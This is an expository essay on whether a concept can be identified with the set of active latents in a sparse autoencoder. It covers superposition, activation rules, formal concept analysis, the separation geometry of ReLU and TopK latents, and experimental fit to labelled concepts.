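# Can a Concept Be Identified with a Set of Active Sparse Autoencoder Latents?

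## Sparse autoencoders and the set of latents they switch on

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. Its input is the vector that the larger network computes at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word) or one image. It converts this vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list. Sparse autoencoders are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers use them to look for concepts inside language and vision models, usually by trying to match each entry in the list to one concept. Another approach is to ignore the sizes of the entries, record only which ones are above zero, and ask whether that set can serve as a symbol for a concept.

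The vector is an *activation*, the long list is its *code*, and each entry of the code is a *latent*. A *feature* is a property that the larger network is supposed to represent, which a latent may or may not capture.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is one coordinate of an activation, and it would be convenient if each neuron had one meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a neuron for the colour blue. Its value would be large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and changing the value by hand would shift the model's output towards or away from blue things. Some neurons come close to this, but many respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language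 model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and another in an older vision model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features cannot each have their own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in very small networks. In one experiment, a model was trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the model kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, each made up of features pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

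In the pentagon, neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is present with strength 1, a reading along either neighbour's direction is about 0.31 even though that neighbour is absent. (Readings along the other two directions are about −0.81, which a cut-off at zero removes.) Elhage and colleagues call these false readings interference. Interference does little harm when features are rare, because two of them seldom occur together and a cut-off can remove small false readings. Realistic networks also have far more room, because although *n* dimensions hold only *n* directions at exact right angles, the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*.

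Superposition in large language models is less certain than the idea's popularity suggests. As Barez and colleagues point out, polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature, and the methods described below can find interpretable latents where there is no superposition, so finding one is not by itself evidence of superposition.

### From an activation to a code

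If an activation is a sum of a few feature directions from a very large set, then recovering those directions is a dictionary learning problem, and there are mathematical results on when such a sum can be decomposed. A sparse autoencoder is a fast, approximate way to do this. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues proposed it as a way to resolve superposition in language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). In the same year, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied it to a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the architecture behind today's language models, in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). According to Anthropic's summary, they extracted more than 4,000 latents from a layer of 512 neurons.

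The autoencoder has two halves. Write *x* for the activation. The encoder computes a score for every latent and then passes the scores through a rule σ that sets most of them to zero:

p = Ex + b

z = σ(p)

Here *E* is a matrix with one row of weights per latent, *b* holds one constant per latent, *p* is the list of scores (the pre-activations) and *z* is the code. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

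x̂ = Dz + c = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Each column dᵢ of the matrix *D* is the direction that latent *i* contributes, zᵢ is how much of it to add, and *c* is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these to make x̂ close to *x* while keeping *z* sparse. Some versions subtract a constant from *x* before encoding, which only changes the value of *b*.

The rule σ fixes what it means for a latent to be active, and three rules matter here.

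ReLU, the oldest of these activation functions, sets zᵢ to pᵢ if pᵢ is positive and to zero otherwise. The training objective adds a penalty on the sum of the strengths, known as the L1 penalty. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains geometrically that the cut-off determines whether a latent comes on and is also the point from which its strength is measured. Raising the cut-off to keep out interference therefore shrinks every genuine reading too.

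JumpReLU separates deciding whether a latent is active from estimating its value. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) gives each latent its own learned threshold θᵢ. The latent's value is pᵢ if pᵢ is above θᵢ, and zero otherwise. The penalty depends on how many latents are active, regardless of their sizes.

TopK keeps the *k* largest pre-activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a threshold of this kind. Most versions then apply ReLU to these *k* values, so fewer than *k* latents may be active. The idea goes back at least to work on images in 2014. Leo Gao and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small and GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), with up to 16 million latents.

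*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between absolute and relative activation. Under ReLU, as under JumpReLU, whether a latent is active doesn't depend on the other latents. Under TopK, a latent is active only if its score is among the k highest, so it can become inactive with its own score unchanged if something else in the input raises other latents' scores.

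### A code worked by hand

The *active set* of an input is the set of latents whose value is above zero. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) calls this set the signature and, for an input with several tokens, takes the union of the tokens' active sets.

In a simple example, an activation has three coordinates, x = (2.0, 1.5, 0.2), and an autoencoder has six latents whose directions come in opposite pairs, as in the 80% case above. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the constants are zero, and every latent uses JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5.

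| Latent | Decoder direction | Pre-activation | Value in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, 0, 0) | −2.0 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −1, 0) | −1.5 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, 0, −1) | −0.2 | 0 |

The code is (2.0, 1.5, 0, 0, 0, 0). The decoder maps it to 2.0·(1, 0, 0) + 1.5·(0, 1, 0) = (2.0, 1.5, 0), which misses the original by 0.2 in the last coordinate. It is easy to confuse the active set, {1, 2}, the strengths, 2.0 and 1.5, and the decoder directions, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which are the same for every input.

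With plain ReLU instead of JumpReLU, latent 3 would also be active, since 0.2 is positive. Setting the constants to −0.5 would make it inactive and give {1, 2} again, but with strengths 1.5 and 1.0, so the reconstruction would be too small. JumpReLU avoids this shrinkage. TopK with *k* = 2 also gives {1, 2} with the original strengths. If the last coordinate were 1.2 instead of 0.2, however, JumpReLU would give {1, 2, 3}, while TopK would still give {1, 2} because latent 3 ranks third.

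If we instead keep JumpReLU and change the activation to (0.6, 3.0, 0.1), the active set is again {1, 2}, with strengths 0.6 and 3.0, although the new activation points about 42 degrees away from the old one. If the active set is the symbol, these two inputs carry the same symbol. Lowering the 0.6 to 0.4 is a much smaller change, but it removes latent 1 from the set.

One advantage of the active set over the strengths is that it does not depend on how each latent is scaled. In a ReLU autoencoder, halving a latent's encoder weights and constant and doubling its decoder direction halves the latent's strength but changes neither the reconstruction nor the active set. Researchers usually fix the length of the decoder directions at 1 because, without some such convention, the strengths have no fixed unit.

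Real active sets contain more than two latents. Barez and colleagues report that common choices of *k* run from 32 to 150, out of thousands or millions of latents. A set meant to stand for one concept would therefore normally be part of the active set, and the other active latents would correspond to whatever else is in the input.

### One latent or a set of latents

Most work with sparse autoencoders relies on a simpler claim, that one latent stands for one concept. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defines an interpretable feature (here, an interpretable latent) as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. To find the concept, researchers collect texts on which the latent's value is high and texts on which it is low, and have a language model describe what the first group has in common. They can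 then check the description by having a model label new texts and comparing the labels with the latent's values. Early examples included latents for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers.

The claim examined here allows a concept to need several latents at once. The obvious advantage is that combinations provide many more labels. With 4,000 latents, there are 4,000 single labels but 7,998,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues add a less obvious advantage, which is that latents that are each ambiguous can be quite specific together. A single latent may be active for several unrelated concepts, while the complete on-off pattern, which fixes the state of every latent, may be too specific and pick out only a tiny group of inputs. Fixing a few chosen latents and leaving the rest free falls somewhere in between. Their formal treatment identifies a concept with a set of inputs. They also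 warn that counting subsets proves little, because different subsets may pick out the same inputs.

The idea is older than sparse autoencoders. Research on neural representation has long distinguished local coding, where one neuron encodes a concept, from distributed coding, where a pattern across many neurons does. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues discussed distributed coding in 1986. In 1990 Paul Smolensky gave a precise account of how distributed patterns might combine, in which the representation of "A and B" is the sum of the representation of A and the representation of B. Smolensky called this superposition too, although his condition concerns addition and does not require more features than dimensions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) starts from this account and illustrates it with an image model, where the activation for a picture of an elephant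 plus the activation for a picture of a pink ball is close to the activation for a picture of both.

This kind of addition uses dense vectors, including the sizes of their entries. Some earlier work dropped the sizes. In 2015, Manaal Faruqui and others, cited by Klindt and colleagues, turned word vectors into sparse codes, and in one variant they reduced every entry to zero or one. When people were asked to spot the word that did not belong in a group, their accuracy rose from 57% with the raw vectors to 71% with the sparse ones.

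Lizée's (2022) proposal about the brain, *The Neuro-Symbolic Brain*, is the most literal version of sparse patterns as symbols. It assigns each symbol a random pattern in which a small, fixed share of neurons is on. Every neuron is either on or off, so Lizée treats the patterns interchangeably as vectors and as sets. Any overlap between two patterns is due to chance and has no meaning, and any sizeable part of a pattern identifies the whole. A network with feedback connections, which he calls a register, pulls a noisy input back to the nearest stored pattern and holds it there. A one-step learning rule ties the pattern in one register to a pattern in another. Lizée used these parts to build a simulated computer that could run short programs, including one that added two numbers digit by digit.

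The sets of active latents in a sparse autoencoder look similar to Lizée's patterns but arise very differently. They result from training the autoencoder to reconstruct activations, not from anyone assigning them. An overlap between two sets is supposed to mean that the inputs share a property. If a latent is missing from a set, no feedback restores it. The sets are also not atomic in Lizée's sense, since each latent has its own direction and perhaps its own meaning. This may make them more informative than his patterns, but it also means they do not automatically behave like symbols.

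### Four tests of a symbol

Lizée's patterns have four properties by design. One would need to show that an active set has them too. This list is a way to organise the evidence, and a longer list would also be defensible.

The first is a definite identity. There has to be a fact about which latents belong to the symbol, and that fact should not depend on accidents such as a score falling just above its threshold or the autoencoder's random initialization.

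A symbol also has to recur when its concept recurs. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, and they illustrate this with the word "bank". The set of latents for "financial institution" should appear in sentences about lenders, however they are worded, but not in sentences about river banks, even though the word is the same.

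If {1, 2} stands for one concept and {5, 9} for another, there should also be a regular way to combine them into the set for both concepts together. The natural candidate is the union, {1, 2, 5, 9}, which is what Smolensky's sum becomes when we ignore the sizes. Bolik and colleagues use the example of a yellow shovel, which is still a shovel, so the latents for "shovel" should stay on when the latents for "yellow" turn on.

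The last test is whether the model uses the active set. In Lizée's machine, the pattern in one register brings up the pattern linked to it in the next, so the machine computes with its symbols. A sparse autoencoder normally sits outside the model it describes. The model's later layers receive the activation *x*, not the code or the list of active latents. An active set could therefore pass the other three tests and still be only a convenient label that an observer puts on the activation. Testing whether it is more than that requires intervening in the model by changing which latents are active and observing the effect on the output.

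## Three ways to define a concept by active latents

Using the set {1, 2} as the symbol for a concept still leaves open which inputs fall under that concept. The strictest definition includes only inputs on which latents 1 and 2 are active and all others are inactive. A looser definition requires latents 1 and 2 to be active and ignores the others. An even looser one could include any input whose set of active latents is close to {1, 2}. These definitions give different results even on a table of four animals.

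### Exact pattern, conjunction and tolerant match

An *exact pattern* specifies whether each latent is active or inactive, so *d* latents allow up to 2^d patterns. Under ReLU and JumpReLU, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space and inactive on the other. The activations that share a pattern fill one flat-sided region, and the regions cover the space without overlap. Within a region, the autoencoder is one linear map plus a constant, because it uses the same encoder rows and decoder directions throughout.

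*SplInterp* (2025) gives the matching result for TopK. TopK keeps the set of *k* latents with the highest total score, and each set's total is a linear function of the activation plus a constant. The regions therefore form a power diagram, which assigns each point to the center with the smallest squared distance after subtracting a constant specific to each center. There is one region for every choice of *k* latents, although some regions may be empty.

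Exact patterns of active latents matter for how the autoencoder computes, but they are too specific to make good concepts. Mentioning a robin in a French sentence would probably produce a different pattern from mentioning one in an English sentence, and the same pattern would hardly ever recur.

A *conjunction* requires the chosen latents to be on and lets the others be on or off. It is the union of all exact patterns in which the chosen latents are on. Zhang and colleagues build their framework on conjunctions. If the set for "bird" is {5, 9}, both of these robins count as birds if latents 5 and 9 are on for each. The drawback is that a conjunction cannot require a latent to be *off*.

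A *tolerant match* can be defined in two ways. The first counts how many of the chosen latents are on, so an input might qualify if at least eight of ten are. The second compares the input's whole active set with a prototype. Bolik and colleagues compare sets by their Jaccard similarity, the number of latents two sets share divided by the number in their union, so {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3} score 2/3. Extra latents lower the Jaccard similarity but don't affect the count. A count threshold therefore relaxes a conjunction, which requires every chosen latent to be on, while a Jaccard threshold relaxes an exact pattern, which requires a similarity of 1.

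Tolerance protects a symbol against noise but makes false matches more likely. *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (2015) calculates how often random patterns match by chance. When each pattern has 4 of 1,024 units on, two patterns share at least 2 units about one time in 14,587. When each has 20 units on and a match requires 10, the chance drops below one in 10^13. *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations* (2016) applies the same reasoning to a stretch of dendrite with *s* synapses that responds when at least θ of them receive input. The match still succeeds if noise silences no more than *s* − θ of those inputs.

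These figures apply to random patterns like Lizée's, but not to sparse autoencoder latents, because two inputs can share half their latents just by coming from the same kind of document. The real rate of false matches has to be measured from data, and will normally be far higher than the calculation for random patterns gives.

### Four animals and four latents

Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of inputs, so for them "bird" is the set of inputs that people would label as birds. A latent also defines a set, the inputs on which it is active. Finding latents for a concept and finding a concept for some latents are therefore the same task of matching a set of one kind with a set of the other.

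This approach uses formal concept analysis, which Rudolf Wille introduced in 1981 to derive a hierarchy of concepts from a table of objects and attributes. Endres and Földiák applied it to neural codes in *Interpreting the neural code with Formal Concept Analysis* (2008), with stimuli as the objects and neurons as the attributes. Zhang and colleagues use inputs as the objects and latents as the attributes.

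A small invented table shows how it works. The latents have tidy names here, which real latents do not.

| Input | a (bird) | b (flies) | c (animal) | d (swims) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | on | on | on | off |
| Penguin | on | off | on | on |
| Bat | off | on | on | off |
| Trout | off | off | on | on |

Two maps connect the rows with the columns. For a set of inputs *C* and a set of latents *M*:

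f(C) = the latents that are active on every input in C

g(M) = the inputs on which every latent in M is active

The second map, g, is the conjunction again. For example, the concept "bird" is the set {robin, penguin}. Robin has {a, b, c} and penguin has {a, c, d}, so the latents they share are f(bird) = {a, c}. Robin and penguin are the only inputs with both *a* and *c* on, so g({a, c}) is "bird" again.

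Conjunctions work less well for "mammal". The only mammal in the table is the bat, so f(mammal) = {b, c}. But *b* and *c* are also on for the robin, so g({b, c}) = {robin, bat}. No other conjunction does better, because the only difference between the two rows is that *a* is off for the bat, and a conjunction cannot require a latent to be off.

An exact pattern also specifies which latents are off, so it can pick out the bat, the only animal with *b* and *c* on and *a* and *d* off. But no single exact pattern picks out the birds, because the robin and the penguin have different patterns. A Jaccard match depends on the prototype. If the prototype for "bird" is the robin's active set, the bat scores 2/3 and the penguin only 1/2, so any cut-off that admits the penguin also admits the bat. If the prototype is {*a*, *c*}, the robin and the penguin both score 2/3 while the bat and the trout score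 1/3, so a cut-off of 1/2 works. The same cut-off fails for "mammal" with the prototype {*b*, *c*}, because it admits the robin, which scores 2/3, as well as the bat, which scores 1. Someone would therefore have to choose a separate cut-off for each concept.

### Closure, extent and intent

The two maps fit together through a rule that mathematicians call a Galois connection:

C ⊆ g(M) if and only if M ⊆ f(C)

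The equivalence holds because both sides mean that every input in *C* activates every latent in *M*. Inclusion reverses because adding inputs can only shrink the set of latents they share, and adding latents can only shrink the set of inputs that activate them all.

The round trip g(f(C)), called the *closure* of *C*, is the smallest region containing *C* that any conjunction can produce. Suppose some other set of latents *M* also covers *C*. By the rule, *M* is part of f(C), so g(f(C)) must lie inside g(M). To test whether a concept has an exact conjunction, one therefore computes the round trip once and checks whether it adds any inputs to *C*. The test requires f(C) to be non-empty, since an empty list of latents picks out every input. It avoids a search through all subsets of latents, which is infeasible for an autoencoder with thousands of them.

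A set of inputs *E* and a set of latents *M* form a *formal concept* when they determine each other, so that M = f(E) and E = g(M). *E* is the concept's extent and *M* is its intent. The four-animal table has seven formal concepts.

| Extent | Intent |
|---|---|
| robin, penguin, bat, trout | {c} |
| robin, penguin | {a, c} |
| robin, bat | {b, c} |
| penguin, trout | {c, d} |
| robin | {a, b, c} |
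| penguin | {a, c, d} |
| none | {a, b, c, d} |

These pairs form a concept lattice when ordered by their extents, with more general concepts higher up. Any two formal concepts have a highest concept below both, called their meet, and a lowest concept above both, called their join. The meet of {robin, penguin} and {robin, bat} contains only the robin. The only latent their intents share is *c*, which is also active for the trout, so their join contains all four animals and the lattice has no node for "bird or flying animal".

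Formal concept analysis also settles which set of latents is the symbol when several sets pick out the same inputs. Latent *a* alone picks out robin and penguin, and so does {a, c}. The closure rule treats these as one concept and takes the larger set as its intent. This defines the symbol uniquely within one table, but the definition depends on which inputs the table includes. A picture of a toy bird might activate *a* but not *c*, and adding it to the table would make {a} and {a, c} pick out different inputs.

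The lattice and the exact patterns also carry different information. In the table, {c} is the intent of a formal concept, but no animal has {c} as its active set. *Topology of nerves and formal concepts* (2019) gives two families of overlapping regions that have the same lattice of extents but different sets of exact patterns. We therefore can't assume that the results of an experiment on conjunctions apply to exact patterns, even on the same autoencoder.

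Földiák noticed the reversal of inclusion in neural codes in 2003, before anyone had applied the full theory to them. He ordered patterns of active neurons by set inclusion and observed that a more general class corresponds to a smaller set of active neurons. In the table, the set grows from {c} for all the animals to {a, c} for the birds and {a, b, c} for the robin.

In *An Application of Formal Concept Analysis to Neural Decoding* (2008), Endres, Földiák and Priss ran the most complete early test on real neurons. They used recordings from a region of a monkey's visual cortex that contains face-responsive cells, converted each cell's response to each image to on or off, and built a lattice from 16 cells and 310 images. Concepts near the top tended to contain human and cartoon faces in general and to have small intents. Lower concepts contained single monkeys and the monkey's own caregivers,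 and the lowest had seven or more cells in their intents. In one part of the lattice, a node for faces and a node for images with "something 'roundish' about them" met at a node whose image was both a face and roundish.

This is suggestive, but the researchers named the nodes by looking at the pictures, so they may have read too much into them. They also wrote that finding out whether a brain uses such a structure would require recordings from many cells at once. Much the same doubt applies to active sets in a sparse autoencoder. More recently, *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same algebra to language models without a sparse autoencoder, by putting thresholds on directions that represent attributes.

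The map *f* keeps a latent only if it is active on every example, so one lost activation can change an intent and everything that depends on it. In a large dataset, f(C) may well be empty even if the autoencoder holds information about *C*. In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues therefore pick the latents whose regions fit the concept best and measure the fit with the F1 score, which is twice the size of the overlap between the two sets, divided by the sum of their sizes. In the small table, the conjunction {a, c} scores 1 for "bird", and {b, c} scores 2/3 for "mammal" because it finds the one mammal but also includes a bird.

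They also distinguish detecting a concept from separating it. A conjunction *detects* a concept if it covers every instance of it, even if it also covers other inputs. It *separates* the concept if it also excludes every other input in the data. {b, c} detects "mammal" but does not separate it. {c} detects every concept in the table, so detection alone does not tell one concept from another.

### Which concepts flat boundaries can enclose

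The latents in the table were given in advance. Whether *any* ReLU latents could separate a concept, if a designer were free to place them, depends only on how the concept's activations are arranged in space.

A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The convex hull of a set, Conv(C), is the smallest convex region that contains it. In two dimensions it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. Let *C* be the activations of the concept and *D* those of all the other inputs. Zhang and colleagues prove two conditions, on the assumption that there are finitely many concepts, each a closed and bounded set:

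One ReLU latent can separate C if and only if Conv(C) does not meet the closure of Conv(D).

Several ReLU latents together can separate C if and only if Conv(C) does not meet the closure of D.

(The closure here is the ordinary geometric one, the set together with its boundary points, and has nothing to do with g(f(C)).)

The second condition differs in that it uses *D* itself rather than its hull. Suppose one activation is at the centre of a plane, (0, 0), and four others are around it at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). If the concept is the centre point, a single latent cannot separate it, because the hull of the other four is a diamond with the centre inside. Two latents can separate it if one is on where x + y is below 0.5 and the other is on where x + y is above −0.5. Both are on at the centre, but only one is on at each outer point. Each latent is also on at two outer points, so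 a researcher who looked at them separately might well call both polysemantic.

Now let the concept be the four outer points. Their hull is the diamond, which contains the centre, so no number of ReLU latents can separate the centre from the outer points. A latent's score at a point between two activations is a weighted average of its scores at those activations, so if it is positive at both, it is positive everywhere between them. Any latent active on all four outer points is therefore also active at the centre. Conversely, a flat boundary can always separate the hull from a non-member outside it. If there are finitely many non-members, all outside the hull, one latent for each is enough to exclude them.

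A tolerant match, which requires only a minimum number of the latents to be active, does not have this limit. It is equivalent to a union of conjunctions, and a union of convex regions need not be convex. For example, if one latent is active where x + y is above 0.5, another is active where x + y is below −0.5, and the match requires at least one of them, then all four outer points match and the centre does not.

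The closure in the conditions handles concepts that have no gap between members and non-members. If the concept is every number from 0 to 1 and the non-members run from just above 1 up to 2, no finite conjunction separates them exactly. The region where a ReLU latent is active excludes its own boundary, so any region that includes 1 also includes some non-members just above it. This hardly matters in practice. The probability of an error can be zero, since the region from −1 to 1 misses only the single point 1.

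A more serious caveat is that in high dimensions, a small sample of activations will pass the test even if the labels are random. In 768 dimensions, the size of the image embeddings in one of the experiments, a single flat boundary can split 769 points in general position in any way. Passing is therefore evidence of a concept only when there are many more examples than dimensions, or when the boundary also works on new examples.

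Zhang and colleagues define a stricter standard, approximation, that partly addresses this. It counts errors over the whole space, including places with no data, so a region that covers a concept plus a large empty area gets a worse score. ReLU conjunctions can approximate a concept arbitrarily closely if and only if the concept is convex, ignoring differences that have zero probability. The number of latents needed depends heavily on dimension. For a smooth convex concept of dimension *r*, they prove an error bound that shrinks in proportion to m^(−2/(r−1)), where *m* is the number of latents. Halving the bound requires multiplying *m* by 2^((r−1)/2), which is 2 in 3 dimensions, 32 in 11, and about 10^15 in 101. Actual errors may fall faster than the bound, but it suggests that short conjunctions will outline high-dimensional concepts rather roughly.

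JumpReLU latents have the same flat boundaries, so the two separation conditions also apply to them. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) describes the inputs that activate a ReLU or JumpReLU latent as a half-space, and those that activate a TopK latent as a union of pyramid-like regions. It argues that ReLU suits concepts that a flat boundary can divide, while TopK suits concepts that differ in angle. Zhang and colleagues give a simple example in which TopK keeps two of three latents, whose scores at a number *x* are 1, x + 2 and −x + 2. The first latent is on at x = −2 and at x = 2, but off at x = 0, where the other two both score 2. A single TopK latent can therefore have a gap in the middle of its region, which no ReLU latent or conjunction of ReLU latents can have.

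### How many sets there are

Suppose that every concept gets its own set of at most *k_c* latents, out of *d*. The number of concepts can then be no larger than the number of such sets:

number of concepts ≤ (d choose 1) + (d choose 2) + … + (d choose k_c)

16,384 latents form 16,384 single-latent sets, 134,209,536 pairs and 732,873,539,584 triples, or about 7.3 × 10^11 sets in total. 182 latents would be enough to give each of a million concepts a distinct set of at most three latents.

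But this is only an upper limit, and many of the sets may be empty or duplicates. The four latents in the table have 15 non-empty subsets. The four that contain both b and d pick out nothing, because no animal in the table both flies and swims. The other eleven pick out only six different groups. Geometry also limits which latents can be active together. Ten latents have 1,024 on-off patterns, but if the activations lie in a plane, the latents' on-off boundaries are ten straight lines, which divide the plane into at most 56 regions, so at least 968 of the patterns cannot occur. In the six-latent autoencoder worked by hand earlier, the latents came in opposite pairs, and no activation can turn on both members of a pair. With TopK, a conjunction of more than *k* latents is empty however large the autoencoder is.

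An opposite problem is that a token with 32 active latents belongs to 4,960 triple conjunctions at once. Some of those triples may reflect one concept, while others will combine, say, a latent for birds with one for the past tense and one for text from a news site. The bound counts both kinds. Whether training produces latents whose intersections follow concepts is an empirical question, and the existence proofs don't answer it because they let a designer put the boundaries wherever they are needed.

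### Whether a concept is more than its instances

So far we have treated the concept "bird" as the set of birds. Many philosophers would object that this set is only the concept's *extension*, the things it applies to, and that the concept itself is something more. Zhang and colleagues contrast a Platonic view, on which a concept exists independently of its instances, with a class-nominalist view, on which a concept is the class of its instances. They adopt the second view because it fits how researchers interpret latents in practice.

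The classic difficulty is that different concepts can have the same instances. The standard example in philosophy is "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys", which mean different things but supposedly apply to the same animals. In the table, "mammal" and "nocturnal animal" would both be {bat}, so no calculation with *f* and *g* could tell them apart.

This objection is weaker than it looks for a language model, because the inputs are pieces of text rather than animals, and sentences about hearts differ from sentences about kidneys. But someone then has to decide which pieces of text belong to "bird", including whether to count "that is not a bird", a sentence about a penguin that never uses the word, or the word "feathers". People settle such cases by consulting their understanding of the concept, so the extension depends on what it was supposed to replace. It can still be used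 to test whether some latents match a labelling, but as an account of what a concept is, it seems circular to me in this setting.

Another problem is that adding an instance can change a concept's set and symbol even when the concept itself hasn't changed. If we add a dog with only *c* on to the table, "mammal" becomes {bat, dog}, its shared latents shrink from {b, c} to {c}, and the round trip returns every animal. A person who understands "mammal" can also apply it to animals they have never encountered, and a list of past cases does not explain how. The approximation standard partly addresses this by scoring points outside the data, but someone must still choose how much weight those points get. Many of them are also vectors that no text or image would produce, so there is no fact about whether they are mammals.

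*Conceptual Alignment with Formal Concept Analysis* (Priss) describes formal concept analysis as a formalisation of concepts that consist of an extent and an intent, and uses it in a thought experiment about how to model mental concepts. Within a fixed table, however, the extent determines the intent, so two concepts with the same instances still get the same latents. The intent is useful for classifying new inputs, since the rule {a, c} can classify a sparrow and the list "robin, penguin" cannot. This is the best reason to treat the active set, rather than the set of inputs, as the candidate symbol.

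Another approach defines a concept as a direction in activation space rather than by which latents are active. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) takes this approach, and counts a concept as recoverable from an autoencoder if some combination of decoder directions with non-negative weights reproduces it. For example, combining the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) with equal weights gives one concept, and combining them with weights of 3 to 1 gives another. Both concepts use the same two latents, so on this view the active set could not identify a concept even in principle, because it omits the weights.

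One clear advantage of the extensional view is that it allows for concepts without names. The set of inputs that activate a latent is a concept whether or not any language has a word for it. Zhang and colleagues cite Nick Cammarata's argument that the well-known neuron for cat faces and car fronts detects a shape common to both. If that is right, the neuron looks polysemantic only because English has no word for the shape. But this standard may be too easy to meet, since every latent then has a concept by definition. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more cautious. It raises the possibility of "concept logging", a running list of the features active at each stage of a model's processing, but allows that some features may correspond to whole propositions, attitudes, or information that is useful to the network but hard for people to interpret. A list of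 active latents would mix these together without marking which entries were concepts.

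## How closely active sets match human concepts

Researchers have measured how well trained latents match human concepts in two ways. Zhang and colleagues start from a labelled concept and pick the latents whose conjunction fits it best. Bolik and colleagues compare the whole active sets of two words or two texts. A concept can pass one test and fail the other. If every bird activates the same three latents along with eighty unrelated ones, the three identify birds perfectly, but the eighty dominate any comparison of whole sets.

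### Choosing latents to fit a label

In the simplest case, Zhang and colleagues generated eight separate clusters of 10,000 points each in a plane, treated each cluster as a concept, and trained ReLU and TopK autoencoders on the points. For each concept, they ranked the latents by individual F1 score and measured the F1 score of the conjunction of the top *N* as *N* grew. A single latent can reach a perfect score of 1 for a cluster on the outside of the arrangement. A cluster surrounded by others is harder because no single straight line can separate it from them. For such a cluster, the best ReLU latent scored 0.405 and a conjunction of seven scored 0.887. With TopK, the score rose from 0.441 with one latent to 0.958 with three.

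This is what the geometry predicts, but the conditions were favorable. The autoencoder had 16 latents for two input dimensions. In the ReLU example, an average of about nine latents were active per point (this average is called L0), so the code was hardly sparse. The scores also come from the best of ten random seeds, and even the score of a single latent varied greatly with the seed.

A concept can also need several latents when its shape is simple. In ReLU autoencoders with the same L0 of nine, the best single latent for the easy outer cluster scored only 0.475, while three together scored 0.996. One well-placed boundary would have been enough to separate the cluster, but training had not produced it.

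The real data were images from Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and sentences from Yelp reviews, each labelled with its review's star rating. The image model DINOv3 turned the images into vectors of 768 numbers, and an OpenAI embedding model turned the sentences into vectors of 1,536. For pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, five ReLU latents raised the score from 0.446 to 0.768. For sentences from one-star reviews, three latents raised it only from 0.541 to 0.590. The labels may partly explain the small gain, since even a neutral sentence like "we arrived at noon" is labelled one-star if its review is.

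Adding latents to a conjunction doesn't help indefinitely, because members of the concept must also activate each one. Suppose a concept has 100 members among 1,100 inputs and the latents activate independently of one another. The F1 score then depends on how many latents are required and how broad each one is.

| Each latent is on for | 1 latent | 3 latents | 5 latents | 10 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
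| 30% of members, 1% of others | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 90% of members, 20% of others | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| 99% of members, 80% of others | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

In the middle row, requiring three latents at once cuts the false members from 200 to 8 and keeps 73 of the 100 true ones. Requiring ten leaves practically no false members, but only 35 true ones. The narrow latents in the top row each cover a different part of the concept, so requiring two at once excludes most of it.

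Zhang and colleagues observed all three patterns. The score typically fell with *N* in very sparse autoencoders, rose and then fell at intermediate sparsity, and rose slowly in dense ones. The best number of latents increased with L0, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.82. In TopK autoencoders, L0 accounted for much of the variation in that number, and the total number of latents for almost none. A larger autoencoder offers many more sets to choose from, but this seems to matter much less than how broad its latents are.

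The case for sets is weaker when TopK autoencoders are compared with ReLU ones. Of the 15 concepts (ten image classes and five star ratings), 13 got their best ReLU score from a conjunction of several latents. But when TopK autoencoders were also allowed, 12 of the 15 got their best overall score from a single TopK latent. Competition with other latents already narrows the region where a TopK latent is active, so one TopK latent can replace several ReLU boundaries. For someone who only wants to find tench in photographs, switching autoencoders would work better than combining latents into a set.

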